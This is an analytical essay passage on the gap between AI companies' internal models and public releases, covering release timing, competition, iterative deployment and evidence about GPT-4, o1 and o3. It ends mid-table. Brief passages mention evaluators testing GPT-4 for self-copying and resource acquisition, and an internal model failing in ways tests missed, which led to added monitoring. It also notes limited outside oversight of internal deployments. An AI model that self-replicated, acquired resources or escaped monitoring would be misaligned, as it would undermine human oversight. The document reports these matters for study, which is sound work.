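Companies have a clear motive to release quickly, because a new model is worth most while nobody else sells one as good, and waiting shortens that time. Suppose a rival will match the model after L days on average, and the chance of this happening is the same every day. If the company releases immediately, it can expect to have the best model on the market for L days. If it waits w days, it can expect only L × exp(−w/L) days, so it loses a fraction 1 − exp(−w/L) of its expected lead.

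GPT-4 led for 352 days. If L is 352 days, delaying a launch by 30 days gives up 8% of the lead. The eight completed company leads between February 2024 and June 2026 averaged 104 days, and with that value the same delay gives up 25%. A month of further testing, bug fixes or cost reduction therefore has to be worth about three times as much to justify the delay. Past leads are only rough estimates of L, but a company clearly loses more from each week of delay when its rivals are close behind than when it is far ahead.

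Close rivals also weaken the safety argument for waiting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer's choice about publishing an AI model's weights, the parameters that anyone could then download and run. Withholding them delays other people only until they obtain a substitute. Commercial launches are a different problem, but the point about substitutes also applies to them. If a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, a company prevents little harm by waiting another month.

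The calculation above makes early release look somewhat too attractive because it treats L as fixed, even though releasing a model also helps rivals copy it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance and the others work out how it was done and reproduce it. By the paper's measure, open models, whose weights anyone can download, matched o1-preview after 8.5 months and Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. A company with a real technical advantage might therefore prefer to keep it private for a while.

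A large company can also lose more from a bad product. Goldman quotes Pichai as saying that OpenAI released a chatbot before Google in 2022 because Google's version still had many problems and people would not have accepted it from Google. A company with many existing users also has less need to release first. Fortune (2024) made this argument about Google, which can add its models to Search, Gmail and Android. It quoted an Nvidia researcher who said Gemini does not need to be the best model to be the most used. The eight months between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro fit this argument.

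One OpenAI insider told Kahn and colleagues that Altman pushed to release o1 almost immediately after training, largely to show investors in a new funding round that the company was still ahead. Many of Murati's teams thought the model was not ready. Members of the OpenAI board's safety committee responded that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely. If the insider is right, competition mattered, but the deadline came from the funding round, not a rival's launch, so comparing release dates would not reveal this pressure.

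Companies act on the losses they expect, which may be larger than the actual losses. Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's record only partly supports the idea that a company waits when it is ahead. OpenAI took 392 days to beat GPT-4 on the ECI, and did so 40 days after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. It may have held back until it had to release more, or it may have had nothing much better ready. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster, not smarter, while it worked towards reasoning models. In its two later leads, of 194 and 216 days, OpenAI released o1 and GPT-5 at its usual interval of about four months.

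### Reinforcement learning as another cause

Release intervals could also have shortened because new versions became quicker to make. Once a company has a good base model, it can apply more reinforcement learning to it and release a better version without repeating pretraining. DeepSeek made R1 this way from V3's base model and released it 25 days after V3.

OpenAI's release interval fell from fourteen months to four with o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Cloutier and colleagues divide the period since 2022 into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), with average release intervals of 213, 120 and 51 days. The 51-day average covers OpenAI and Anthropic together, and if it pools their releases, each company's own interval was about 100 days. More strong rivals also appeared in these years, so the falling averages are consistent with either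 reasoning models or competition speeding up releases.

Differences between companies are more informative, because all of them faced much the same competition:

| Company | What happened to its release intervals | Relation to the two causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 120 days until its first reasoning model, then 87, 75, 55 and 56 | Fits both |
| OpenAI | Fell to about four months with its first reasoning model, then stayed there in 2025 | Fits reinforcement learning better |
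| Google | 238 days from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, to Gemini 3 Pro | Neither cause was enough |
| Meta | Lengthened from 96 to 256 and then 368 days | Competition was not enough |

OpenAI set five company records in both 2024 and 2025, while its rivals' total rose from 11 to 16. If competition had been the main influence on OpenAI's pace, it should have set more records in 2025. The intervals between its records shortened to about 70 days in 2026, as rivals' records reached a rate of 24 a year. That fits competition better, though improved training methods could also have shortened the intervals.

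Most plausibly, reinforcement learning made frequent releases possible and competition gave companies a reason to make them. Meta faced that competition, but its Llama 4 Maverick was not a reasoning model and scored well below the leaders. Google had both reinforcement learning and competition and still took eight months, perhaps because it had less to lose from being second.

Reinforcement learning on an old base model cannot be the whole explanation either. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research for training, told reporters that GPT-5.2 included improvements in pretraining, according to Kahn. VentureBeat gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the end date of its training data, as 31 August 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5 more than three weeks earlier, so GPT-5.2's training data included newer material than GPT-5's could have. OpenAI may have updated an existing base model rather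 than started a new one. Either way, it released GPT-5.2 102 days after the cutoff, which suggests that pretraining work also fits into a four-month interval.

Pressure from rivals shortens the wait between finishing a model and releasing it. Faster training shortens the time needed to make the next model and can leave that wait unchanged. Dates from inside the companies would distinguish these two causes better than release dates can. The difference matters for hidden capability because the average number of unreleased models that staff are using equals the wait divided by the release interval. With a seven-month wait, a company that releases a model every fourteen months has one unreleased model in use half the time. If it releases every three and a half months with the same wait, it has two in use.

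## The view that frequent releases leave little hidden

Few dates from inside the companies are public, so people who think that companies hide little argue mainly from incentives. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, set out the fullest version of the argument in 2026. It has four steps:

1. The leading companies are close behind one another.
2. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and its advantage over rival products shrinks while it waits.
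3. Companies therefore release a model soon after they finish training and testing it.
4. Insiders therefore see little that outsiders will not see shortly afterwards.

### The argument from competition

The release dates support the claim that rivals are close, since the median time a company held the lead on the ECI was only 78 days. Shlegeris gives the example of OpenAI, whose lead has shrunk considerably since it launched ChatGPT. He thinks the company "probably can't afford to sit on a leading model for seven months anymore".

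The delay formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much time in the lead a company would give up by waiting seven months. When rivals took about 352 days to catch up, as they did with GPT-4, the wait meant giving up 45% of the expected time in the lead. At the more recent average of 104 days, it means giving up 87%. The top ECI score also rises by about 14 points a year, so an unreleased model that is three points better than anything on sale loses that advantage in about 78 days. In practice, the advantage would last somewhat longer, because some of that rise comes from the company's own releases.

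Companies could compete just as closely with long waits. If every company held each model for six months before release, customers would see the same close race, half a year late. But any company that cut its wait to five months would gain a month on the others, giving them the same reason to cut theirs. Without an agreement between companies, waits should fall to the time needed for testing, safety work and preparing servers. Shlegeris does not spell this out, but it is probably the best reason to expect competition to shorten the wait as well as the release interval.

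Shlegeris claims only that companies release models fairly quickly "after they finish training and evaluations". If staff used a new model for two months while their colleagues tested it, and the company released it a week after the tests ended, his claim would be true, but the wait would still be more than two months. Competition mostly removes delays that a company can easily avoid, and the testing time remains unless the company also hurries its tests.

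The last step also depends on how much insiders learn from early access. Shlegeris points out that the reaction to ChatGPT surprised even people who had worked on it, and that DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies. Employees have early access only to their own company's models and must wait for news of rivals' models like everyone else, although some companies are good at following rumours.

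### Evidence of a trend

In January 2025, Alex Lintz advised people worried about AI to consider jobs at leading AI companies. He wrote in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that researchers there already had "far more advanced models" and mentioned a trend towards long periods of purely internal use. Lukas Finnveden, then a research analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, replied in a comment that he would have thought the trend was "neutral or towards shorter".

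Finnveden checked this against a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* also reports the remark. Anthropic had released two versions of that model, one about seven months before the remark and the other about three. The delay between training and release was therefore two to five months if Amodei meant the older version, or six to nine months if he meant the newer one. Finnveden's figure for GPT-4 was seven months, the same as Shlegeris's.

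A range of two to nine months does not show whether waits had become longer or shorter than GPT-4's seven months. Finnveden also notes that Amodei may have meant the end of pretraining or the end of post-training, which could be months apart. The comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt Lintz's trend, but only weak evidence for the opposite trend. Finnveden later joined Redwood Research, so he and Shlegeris are not entirely independent sources.

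### Shlegeris's crystal ball

Shlegeris also estimates how much of an advantage insiders have. He compares a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with access to its private information, to a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. He asks what *n* would make the two equally useful for learning things that help make AI go well, and his median guess is 2.5 months.

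He says he is not very sure of this figure. It is similar to the median answer from AI company staff he has asked, but he does not say how many he asked. He would like someone to do a proper survey. The comparison also leaves out other benefits of the job, such as access to the newest models for research.

Shlegeris considers knowledge of safety work the most important part of what the 2.5 months covers, ahead of early knowledge of new models. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains models to behave well, which problems come up and how the company deals with them. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Frontier companies have published very little about it. Employees can also judge how their colleagues would react to evidence that a model was pursuing the wrong goals. Some staff he knows have moderately changed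 their views on this kind of risk because of inside information, while others say it made little difference.

Model capabilities come second. Shlegeris's main examples of valuable early knowledge are GPT-4 and o1, which OpenAI kept secret for ten months. Algorithms come last. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide a training budget between model size and data, before DeepMind published them. He suspects that companies have fewer such secrets now, partly because open models are not far behind closed ones.

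The 2.5 months is not an estimate of the wait before release, because the crystal ball shows news from every company, while the job gives early access to only one. Suppose three companies are equally informative, each keeps its models for *w* months before release, and all that matters is learning about models early. The ball then gives *n* months of news from three companies and the job gives *w* months from one, so they are equally useful when 3*n* = *w*. Under these assumptions, an *n* of 2.5 months would mean a wait of 7.5 months.

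The actual wait could be much shorter than Shlegeris's estimate suggests, because he values the job largely for information about safety work. His estimate also depends on how much he already knows. He often talks to researchers at the companies and hears rumours, so most outsiders would learn more from the same job. Even a technical employee does not see everything, because companies restrict some information internally. Shlegeris guesses that having such a job would close more than half of the gap between what he knows and what the chief executive knows.

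### What OpenAI staff have said

In mid-2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune in an interview that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes the remark. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took it to suggest that no major leap was imminent.

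OpenAI released o1-preview that September, which scored seven points above GPT-4o on the ECI. The company was already working on the new method when Murati spoke. Her remark may have been accurate about the models OpenAI had finished by then, but it gave little indication of what the company would soon release.

In mid-2025 another OpenAI employee reportedly said that public models were close to the company's best. The evidence is two forum threads, *OpenAI staff member verifies that general users can access nearly cutting-edge AI* and *OpenAI staff member verifies that current public models are nearly cutting-edge technology*. Neither thread names the employee, quotes the statement or links to it, so this report deserves much less weight than Murati's statement.

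The anonymous users who replied mostly found the claim plausible for commercial reasons. One argued that a company that spends billions developing models can recover the money only if many people use them. Another guessed that public models were three to six months behind the best internal ones, which they considered a small gap. At 14 ECI points a year, that lag equals 3.5 to 7 points. The upper figure is as large as the step from GPT-4o to o1-preview, so someone could accept the same estimate and still think that companies hide a lot.

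### Iterative deployment

OpenAI also gives a safety reason for releasing models often. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases gradually better systems, watches how people use and misuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that laboratory tests cannot predict every use or abuse of a model, and that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI. Murati gave a similar reason in her interview, saying that access to nearly the best models gives people a sense of their abilities and risks and lets them prepare.

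OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, bases the policy on a view of how AI will develop. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. In that case, developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

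The policy requires small steps between releases but allows a long wait before each one. OpenAI defended long waits in its 2023 statement. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and wrote that later models might need longer.

The steps between releases have not always been small. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and changes are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. The company's smaller steps in 2025 were closer to the minor changes he described than the jumps to o1-preview and o1 were.

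More recently, OpenAI has used the term "iterative deployment" for models that the public does not have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use it again. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Gradual release inside a company may well be sensible, but it means the public waits longer for the model.

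Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the 2025 post's account of the GPT-2 release. OpenAI had announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It later released a partial version, then the full model months after the announcement. The post presents this as an example of the exaggerated caution that came from expecting a sudden jump. Nolan reports that Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, said OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment, because it released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one. He said none of this depended on expecting a jump.

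Brundage praised most of the post. But he worried that its account of GPT-2 would make caution look alarmist and shift the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before holding anything back. If he is right about GPT-2, OpenAI's policy began with a delay of several months. That delay hid little from the public, because OpenAI described the model at the start and explained why it was withholding the release.

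### Interested staff and large leads

One objection is that company staff have an interest in saying that the public gets nearly the best models the companies have. Saying so reassures customers who want the latest technology and regulators who worry about secret systems. But a company raising money may prefer investors to believe that it has something much better in the lab. These interests are a reason to give the statements little weight, though they do not show that the statements are false. The argument from competition is less vulnerable to this objection because it relies more on release dates and commercial incentives than on what staff say.

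A more serious problem, which Shlegeris concedes, is that competitive pressure depends on rivals being close. If one company pulled well ahead, for instance because its AI systems sped up its research, it would have less reason to release its best models and could keep them for its own work. He expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, but to grow if one company pulls ahead like this. He writes that AI companies "might also be at their most secretive" when information matters most.

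Shlegeris adds that outsiders could learn less about models even if companies release them promptly. Companies increasingly sell finished products, such as research assistants and programming agents, which earn higher margins than access to the underlying model. Customers can see the results but may not be able to tell what the model did to produce them.

OpenAI did not noticeably slow its releases in 2024 and 2025 when it had a large public lead, which could mean that a lead of six or seven months is too short to remove the pressure to release. OpenAI also could not see its rivals' unreleased models, so it could not be sure how far ahead it was. That uncertainty gives a leader a reason to keep releasing, but a company with good information about its rivals, or a large enough internal lead, could safely stop.

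## The view that releases are snapshots of a moving frontier

Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, that competition can also give a company a reason to keep a model to itself. They wrote that every model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spends months inside its company for safety tests, evaluations and refinement before release. They welcome this work, but the company's researchers keep developing the next models in the meantime, so a newly released product shows what the company could do some months earlier.

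They think this difference could grow, and that companies may never release some important systems. As AI gets better at programming and research, a company can use its newest model to build the next one, and selling that model would give rivals the same help. Shlegeris's argument is based only on what a model earns from customers, but a model that speeds up research is also valuable before release, and loses some of that value once competitors can buy it. In their longer report, Acharya and Delaney name AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields where internal systems are most likely to be well ahead of released ones.

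The essay offers little evidence about the size of the lead. Besides OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model, it mentions Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that only Google's engineers can use. Google trained it on its own data, so it may be better at Google's code without being more capable in general. The essay also mentions that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models in July 2025. xAI evidently had many more models than it sold, but the number alone doesn't show that any of them was better than Grok 4.

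### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers what companies would do with a model that could significantly speed up AI research. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such a model internal, four expected a public release, and six gave answers in between, such as that it would depend on the company. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments will increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use.

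The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Another, raised in ten, was scarce computing capacity, since chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, selling access would be the better use of that computing only if customers paid more than ten times its cost.

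Financial pressure to release also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought that researchers overestimate the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to show investors. A researcher at a frontier company said that AI companies know little about other industries, so they gain more by selling to businesses in those industries than by automating everything themselves. Others expected governments to step in, or employees to leak the secrets anyway.

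A company could also do both. One PhD student expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. Customers would then see frequent releases while the best model stayed inside the company.

These interviews are better evidence about motives than about what companies did in 2024 and 2025. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. They also asked about future models that could do much of the research themselves. Two interviewees named a decision to keep models internal for research as a milestone to watch for, which suggests they did not think it had happened yet.

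Releases would be snapshots of a moving frontier even if companies weren't becoming more secretive, as long as they wait before each release and keep making progress during the wait.

### The age of a public model

Call the wait *L* and the release interval *T*, and let a model's age be the time since staff could first use it. On release day the public's model is *L* months old. It gets a month older every month, and just before the next release its age is *L* + *T*. Then the new model replaces it and the age drops back to *L*. A graph of the age over time looks like the teeth of a saw, and since each tooth rises in a straight line, the average is halfway up:

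average age = *L* + *T*/2

Suppose that the internal frontier improves steadily by *v* index points a year, and that each release was the best model the company had when its wait began. The public is then behind by *v* times the age of its model:

average capability gap = *v* × (*L* + *T*/2)

with *L* and *T* in years. For Larkfield, the invented company with a seven-month wait and a release every quarter, the age goes from seven months to ten and averages 8.5.

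Real intervals are uneven, which makes the average age higher. If a company leaves one month between two releases and then seven months before the next, its average interval is four months, and half of that is two. But seven days out of eight fall in the long interval, when the product is usually older. The average time since the last release is (1² + 7²)/(2 × 8), or about 3.1 months. In general, the term *T*/2 becomes

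E[*T*²] / (2E[*T*])

where E stands for the average over all intervals.

Engineers know this result from queueing theory. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys its use in networks where a sensor sends readings to a distant monitor, to work out how old the monitor's newest reading is. For Google's Pro models, with intervals of 267, 48 and 238 days, the formula gives an average of 118 days since the last release, compared with 92 if the releases had been evenly spaced. OpenAI's three main steps in 2025 were all close to four months, so uneven spacing adds less than a day to the average.

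The survey also covers delays that vary from model to model. Each model's delay then counts in proportion to the time between its first internal use and that of the previous model. If a company delays the release of its biggest and rarest models longest, its public model will be older than its average delay suggests.

Yates and colleagues also point out that sending updates faster can leave the monitor with older information, because the updates start to queue. A company could have the same problem. If its testers need a month for each model and receive a new one every three weeks, each model waits longer than the last. The company can avoid this by testing only the newest model or by testing less. The wait and the release interval are therefore not fully independent, although the examples below treat them as if they were.

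### Faster releases with faster progress

Suppose a company holds each finished model for three months before releasing it, and goes from one release a year to one every four months. The average age of its public model falls from nine months to five. If progress stayed at 8 points a year, the capability gap would fall from 6.0 points to 3.3. But if progress also sped up to 15 points a year, the gap would be 6.25 points, slightly more than the original 6.0.

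| Case | Wait (months) | Interval (months) | Average age (months) | Points a year | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait, yearly releases | 3 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Short wait, frequent releases | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 6.25 |
| Long wait, yearly releases | 7 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 8.7 |
| Long wait, frequent releases | 7 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 11.25 |

The result depends heavily on how the wait before release changed. If it fell from seven months to three as releases became more frequent, the gap between public models and the internal frontier shrank from 8.7 points to 6.25. If it stayed at seven months, the gap grew to 11.25 points. The release dates and the speed of progress are the same in both cases.

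However often a company releases models, the public model's average age cannot fall below *L*. If a company released a new model every night, each one three months after staff first used it, the public would still be three months behind, a gap of 3.75 points at 15 points a year. Shortening the wait by one month lowers the average age as much as shortening the release interval by two months. At 24 points a year, a three-month wait alone produces a gap of 6 points, so more frequent releases could not bring the gap below the 6.0 points of the slow period.

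Averaging also hides a change in how the gap varies. With yearly releases and a three-month wait, the gap is 2 points on release day and 10 points just before the next release. With releases every four months and faster progress, it moves between 3.75 and 8.75. Customers no longer fall as far behind, but each new model is further from the internal frontier on release day. Someone who judges companies' internal capability by each launch would therefore underestimate it by more than before, even though launches come three times as often.

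### How fast the frontier moves

The rates of 8 and 15 points are rounded from Epoch AI's analysis of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI took the highest ECI score at each date, which gave 17 record-setting models, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The lines fit best with the break at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, an increase of about 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

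The estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 17 data points. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them. The break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the statistical criterion. It did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would have no break.

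The uncertainty is large enough to change whether the gap shrinks or grows in the example with a three-month wait. The average age falls from nine months to five, so the gap stays the same if progress speeds up by a factor of 9/5, or 1.8, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's central estimate. At the lower end of Epoch AI's interval the gap would shrink by 28%, and at the upper end it would grow by 72%. The conclusion is more secure when the wait falls from seven months to three, because progress would have to speed up by a factor of 2.6 to cancel the improvement.

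The earlier slope also hides the long standstill after GPT-4, since most of the 8.3 points a year came from GPT-4 and the models before it. The index cannot show whether progress inside the companies was just as slow then, because nearly all the models it scores have been released.

Later work supports an acceleration but describes it differently. The newer rate of 14 points a year covers only the period since the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI estimates 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At these rates, the gap in the example goes from 4.5 points to 5.8. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted later models on four measures of capability. Progress had sped up on three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by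 a trend two to three times as steep.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without tools, which is not how companies have recently trained their models to work. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. In fields where answers are harder to check, *v* may have risen less, in which case more frequent releases would have narrowed the gap there.

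### Public and internal speed

The formula requires the speed of a company's internal frontier, but Epoch AI measures the public frontier of the whole industry. OpenAI's main line gained 10.6 points from o1 to GPT-5.2, or 10.8 points a year. If its internal models improved at that rate and it waited three months before each release, its average gap in 2025 was about 4.5 points instead of 6.25.

Public and internal speeds also differ while the wait is changing. If the wait stays at seven months, the public frontier moves at the same speed as the internal one, seven months behind. If the wait then falls to three months, the public frontier rises faster than the internal one until it has made up four months of progress. Spread over the twenty months from April 2024 to December 2025, those four extra months would make public progress look 20% faster than internal progress. A public speed of 15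 points would then mean an internal speed of 12.5, and the gap at the end would be 5.2 points. If waits became longer, the internal frontier would be moving faster than the public one.

When releases are rare, the best public score stays flat for months and then jumps, so a change to frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI guarded against this error by repeating its analysis with scores that rise gradually between releases, and it reached the same conclusions. It could not correct in this way for changes in the delay before release, because release data do not include the dates when models first ran inside their companies.

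Estimates of *v* are also out of date by at least the length of the wait. If the acceleration reached the public in April 2024, it began inside the companies in January 2024 if the wait was three months, or in September 2023 if it was seven. Suppose a company's speed doubles from 15 to 30 points a year on the day it first uses a new model, and it releases that model three months later. On release day, outsiders using the old trend would estimate a gap of 3.75 points, but the real gap would be 7.5.

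People who expect AI to automate AI research worry about that kind of sudden change. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, describes a loop in which a company uses its internal model to help develop a better one, then uses the better one to do the same. Each round could be faster than the one before. The public would benefit from the same speed-up later, but a fixed three-month wait before release would cover more progress each time. Charnock and colleagues add that internal deployments of this kind currently face limited outside oversight.

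Companies can measure how fast their internal capabilities improve. According to a page of notes about Epoch AI, Anthropic built its own internal version of the index, which covers about 300 models and relies mostly on benchmarks that Anthropic has not published. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, but comparing its slope before and after a change in research methods would still be informative.

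### Progress in jumps

The formula assumes that the internal frontier improves a little every day. If the company instead gets a new usable model only every *S* months, its staff also spend most of their time with a model that is no longer new, *S*/2 months old on average. The public is behind what the staff have by

*v* × (*L* + *T*/2 − *S*/2)

If every internal model eventually goes on sale, *S* equals *T*, and the average gap is *v* × *L*. For example, Larkfield's time gap was six months for two-thirds of each quarter and nine months for the rest, so it averaged seven months, the same as its wait.

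If internal models improve in one step per product, releasing models more often does not reduce the average gap. In the example, with a constant three-month wait, the gap rises from 2.0 points at the slower rate of progress to 3.75 at the faster one. If the wait also falls from seven months to three, the gap drops from 4.7 points to 3.75. Anthropic's staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, so internal progress is probably somewhere between steady improvement and one step per product. With a new snapshot every month and a constant three-month wait, the gap in the example is about 5.7 points before the change and 5.6 after it.

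Jumps also vary in size, so the gap on a particular day can be far from the average. The day before a release, however long the wait has been, the company already has a model that beats the best public one by at least the size of the coming jump. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-mini raised the best public score from 130.0 to 136.6 on 12 September 2024. The next twelve records each added between 0.3 and 6.0 points. An average gap of 6.25 points is compatible with months when a company has almost nothing better than its product and months when it has a new kind of model.

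A point on the index may also mean different things at different levels. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. If METR's time horizon doubles every five points, a model 6.0 points better than GPT-4o, whose horizon is about 9 minutes, would manage tasks of about 21 minutes, a gain of 12 minutes. Epoch AI lists a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, so a model 6.25 points better than that would manage tasks of almost five and a half hours, a gain of more than three hours.

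The gap in points can also leave out a lead in one subject, since Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get low scores. If the index can only rank models reliably, comparing 6.0 points with 6.25 means little. The ages do not depend on the scale, and with a constant three-month wait the average still falls from nine months to five.

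## How long o1, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini existed before release

Companies seldom publish the date when staff could first use a model, but other dates put limits on how long it existed before release. A model existed by the time its company published test results for it or an outside evaluator had a copy, so the time from that date to release is a minimum. The finished model came after the last month in its training data, and after any statement by an executive that work was unfinished, so the time from either of those dates to release is a maximum.

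### GPT-4's seven months

GPT-4 is the usual baseline because OpenAI disclosed more about it than about its successors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it to the public on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later. The longer figure is more likely because OpenAI also wrote that it had been working on the model and its deployment plan "since early August".

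OpenAI kept changing the model during those seven months. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, had access to several early versions but not the one OpenAI launched, which could take in more text at once and solved some problems better. The final version therefore existed for less than seven months before release.

August 2022 is still a sensible starting point because GPT-4 had most of its ability by then. OpenAI found that the base model did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions as the version trained further with human feedback.

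Reasoning models such as o1 get much more of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining than GPT-4 did. The end of pretraining is therefore a poor guide to when staff first had a better model than the public. A fair comparison of how long GPT-4 and o1 existed before release would count o1's time from the date reinforcement learning had produced a strong model, but that date is harder to find out.

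### Q*, Strawberry and o1

In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers were excited about a project called Q*, in which a model had solved grade-school math problems. In July 2024 it reported that the project was now code-named Strawberry. Two people told Reuters that earlier that year they had seen demonstrations of Q* answering science and math questions that no commercial model could answer. In late August The Information reported that OpenAI had shown Strawberry to US national-security officials over the summer and was using it to produce training data for a model called Orion. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September.

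Shlegeris counts ten months of secrecy for o1, starting from the first reports of Q*. This measures the age of a research method, which can be much older than the first good model that uses it. Researchers usually try an idea on small models and easy problems and find out what fails before spending a large amount of computing on it. GPT-4 would have been almost six years old at launch if counted the same way, because it uses the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

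GPT-4 already had the ability that Reuters described in 2023. It had scored 92% on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, although OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in the model's training data. Researchers were presumably excited about how Q* reached its answers and what the method might eventually achieve. Someone with access to Q* in November 2023 would have learned something important about the future of AI, but might not have got better help with mathematics than a ChatGPT subscriber.

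The demonstrations in early 2024 are more relevant. If the two people described them accurately, OpenAI had a hidden lead in mathematics and science up to eight months before it released o1-preview. But the demonstrated system may have been an earlier model than o1-preview, and it may have needed too much computing power for regular use. If the August report is right that staff were already using Strawberry to produce training data, they had a usable version at least 16 days before the release. The insider's claim that Altman wanted to release o1 almost immediately after training suggests a short wait.

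The full version of o1 existed for at least 84 days before release. OpenAI published its results on 12 September, when it released the preview, and gave ChatGPT subscribers access on 5 December. Some of that time went into testing, including a joint pre-deployment test by the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The best public model in those twelve weeks was o1-mini, which is 6.0 points below o1 on Epoch AI's index. The gap may have been smaller in September, because OpenAI had time to train o1 further before the December release. The capability was hidden only in the sense that the public could not use it, since OpenAI had said that a better model existed.

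### The two versions of o3

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, 15 days after the full o1 reached ChatGPT subscribers. Willison, who took notes during the broadcast, recorded 96.7% for o3 on AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 83.3% for o1. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 87.7% and 78.0%. OpenAI had published the o1 figures in September, so the comparison may slightly overstate o3's lead over the version of o1 that subscribers had.

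Two other o3 results attracted more attention. On FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished research-level mathematics problems, o3 scored just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

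OpenAI can hardly have built o3 in the 15 days between releasing the full o1 and announcing o3. ARC Prize's tests alone covered 500 puzzles at two levels of computing and used about 15 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. So o3, or something close to it, almost certainly existed when the full o1 came out, and the best public model was already behind OpenAI's best internal one. This is unusually good evidence that releases are snapshots, because OpenAI itself published the better model's scores. It does not show how long staff had been using o3.

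OpenAI began a restricted release of o3 on the day it announced the model, by letting researchers apply for access for safety testing. The public release came 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the publicly released model was different from the one it had announced.

| | Version shown in December 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
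|---|---|---|
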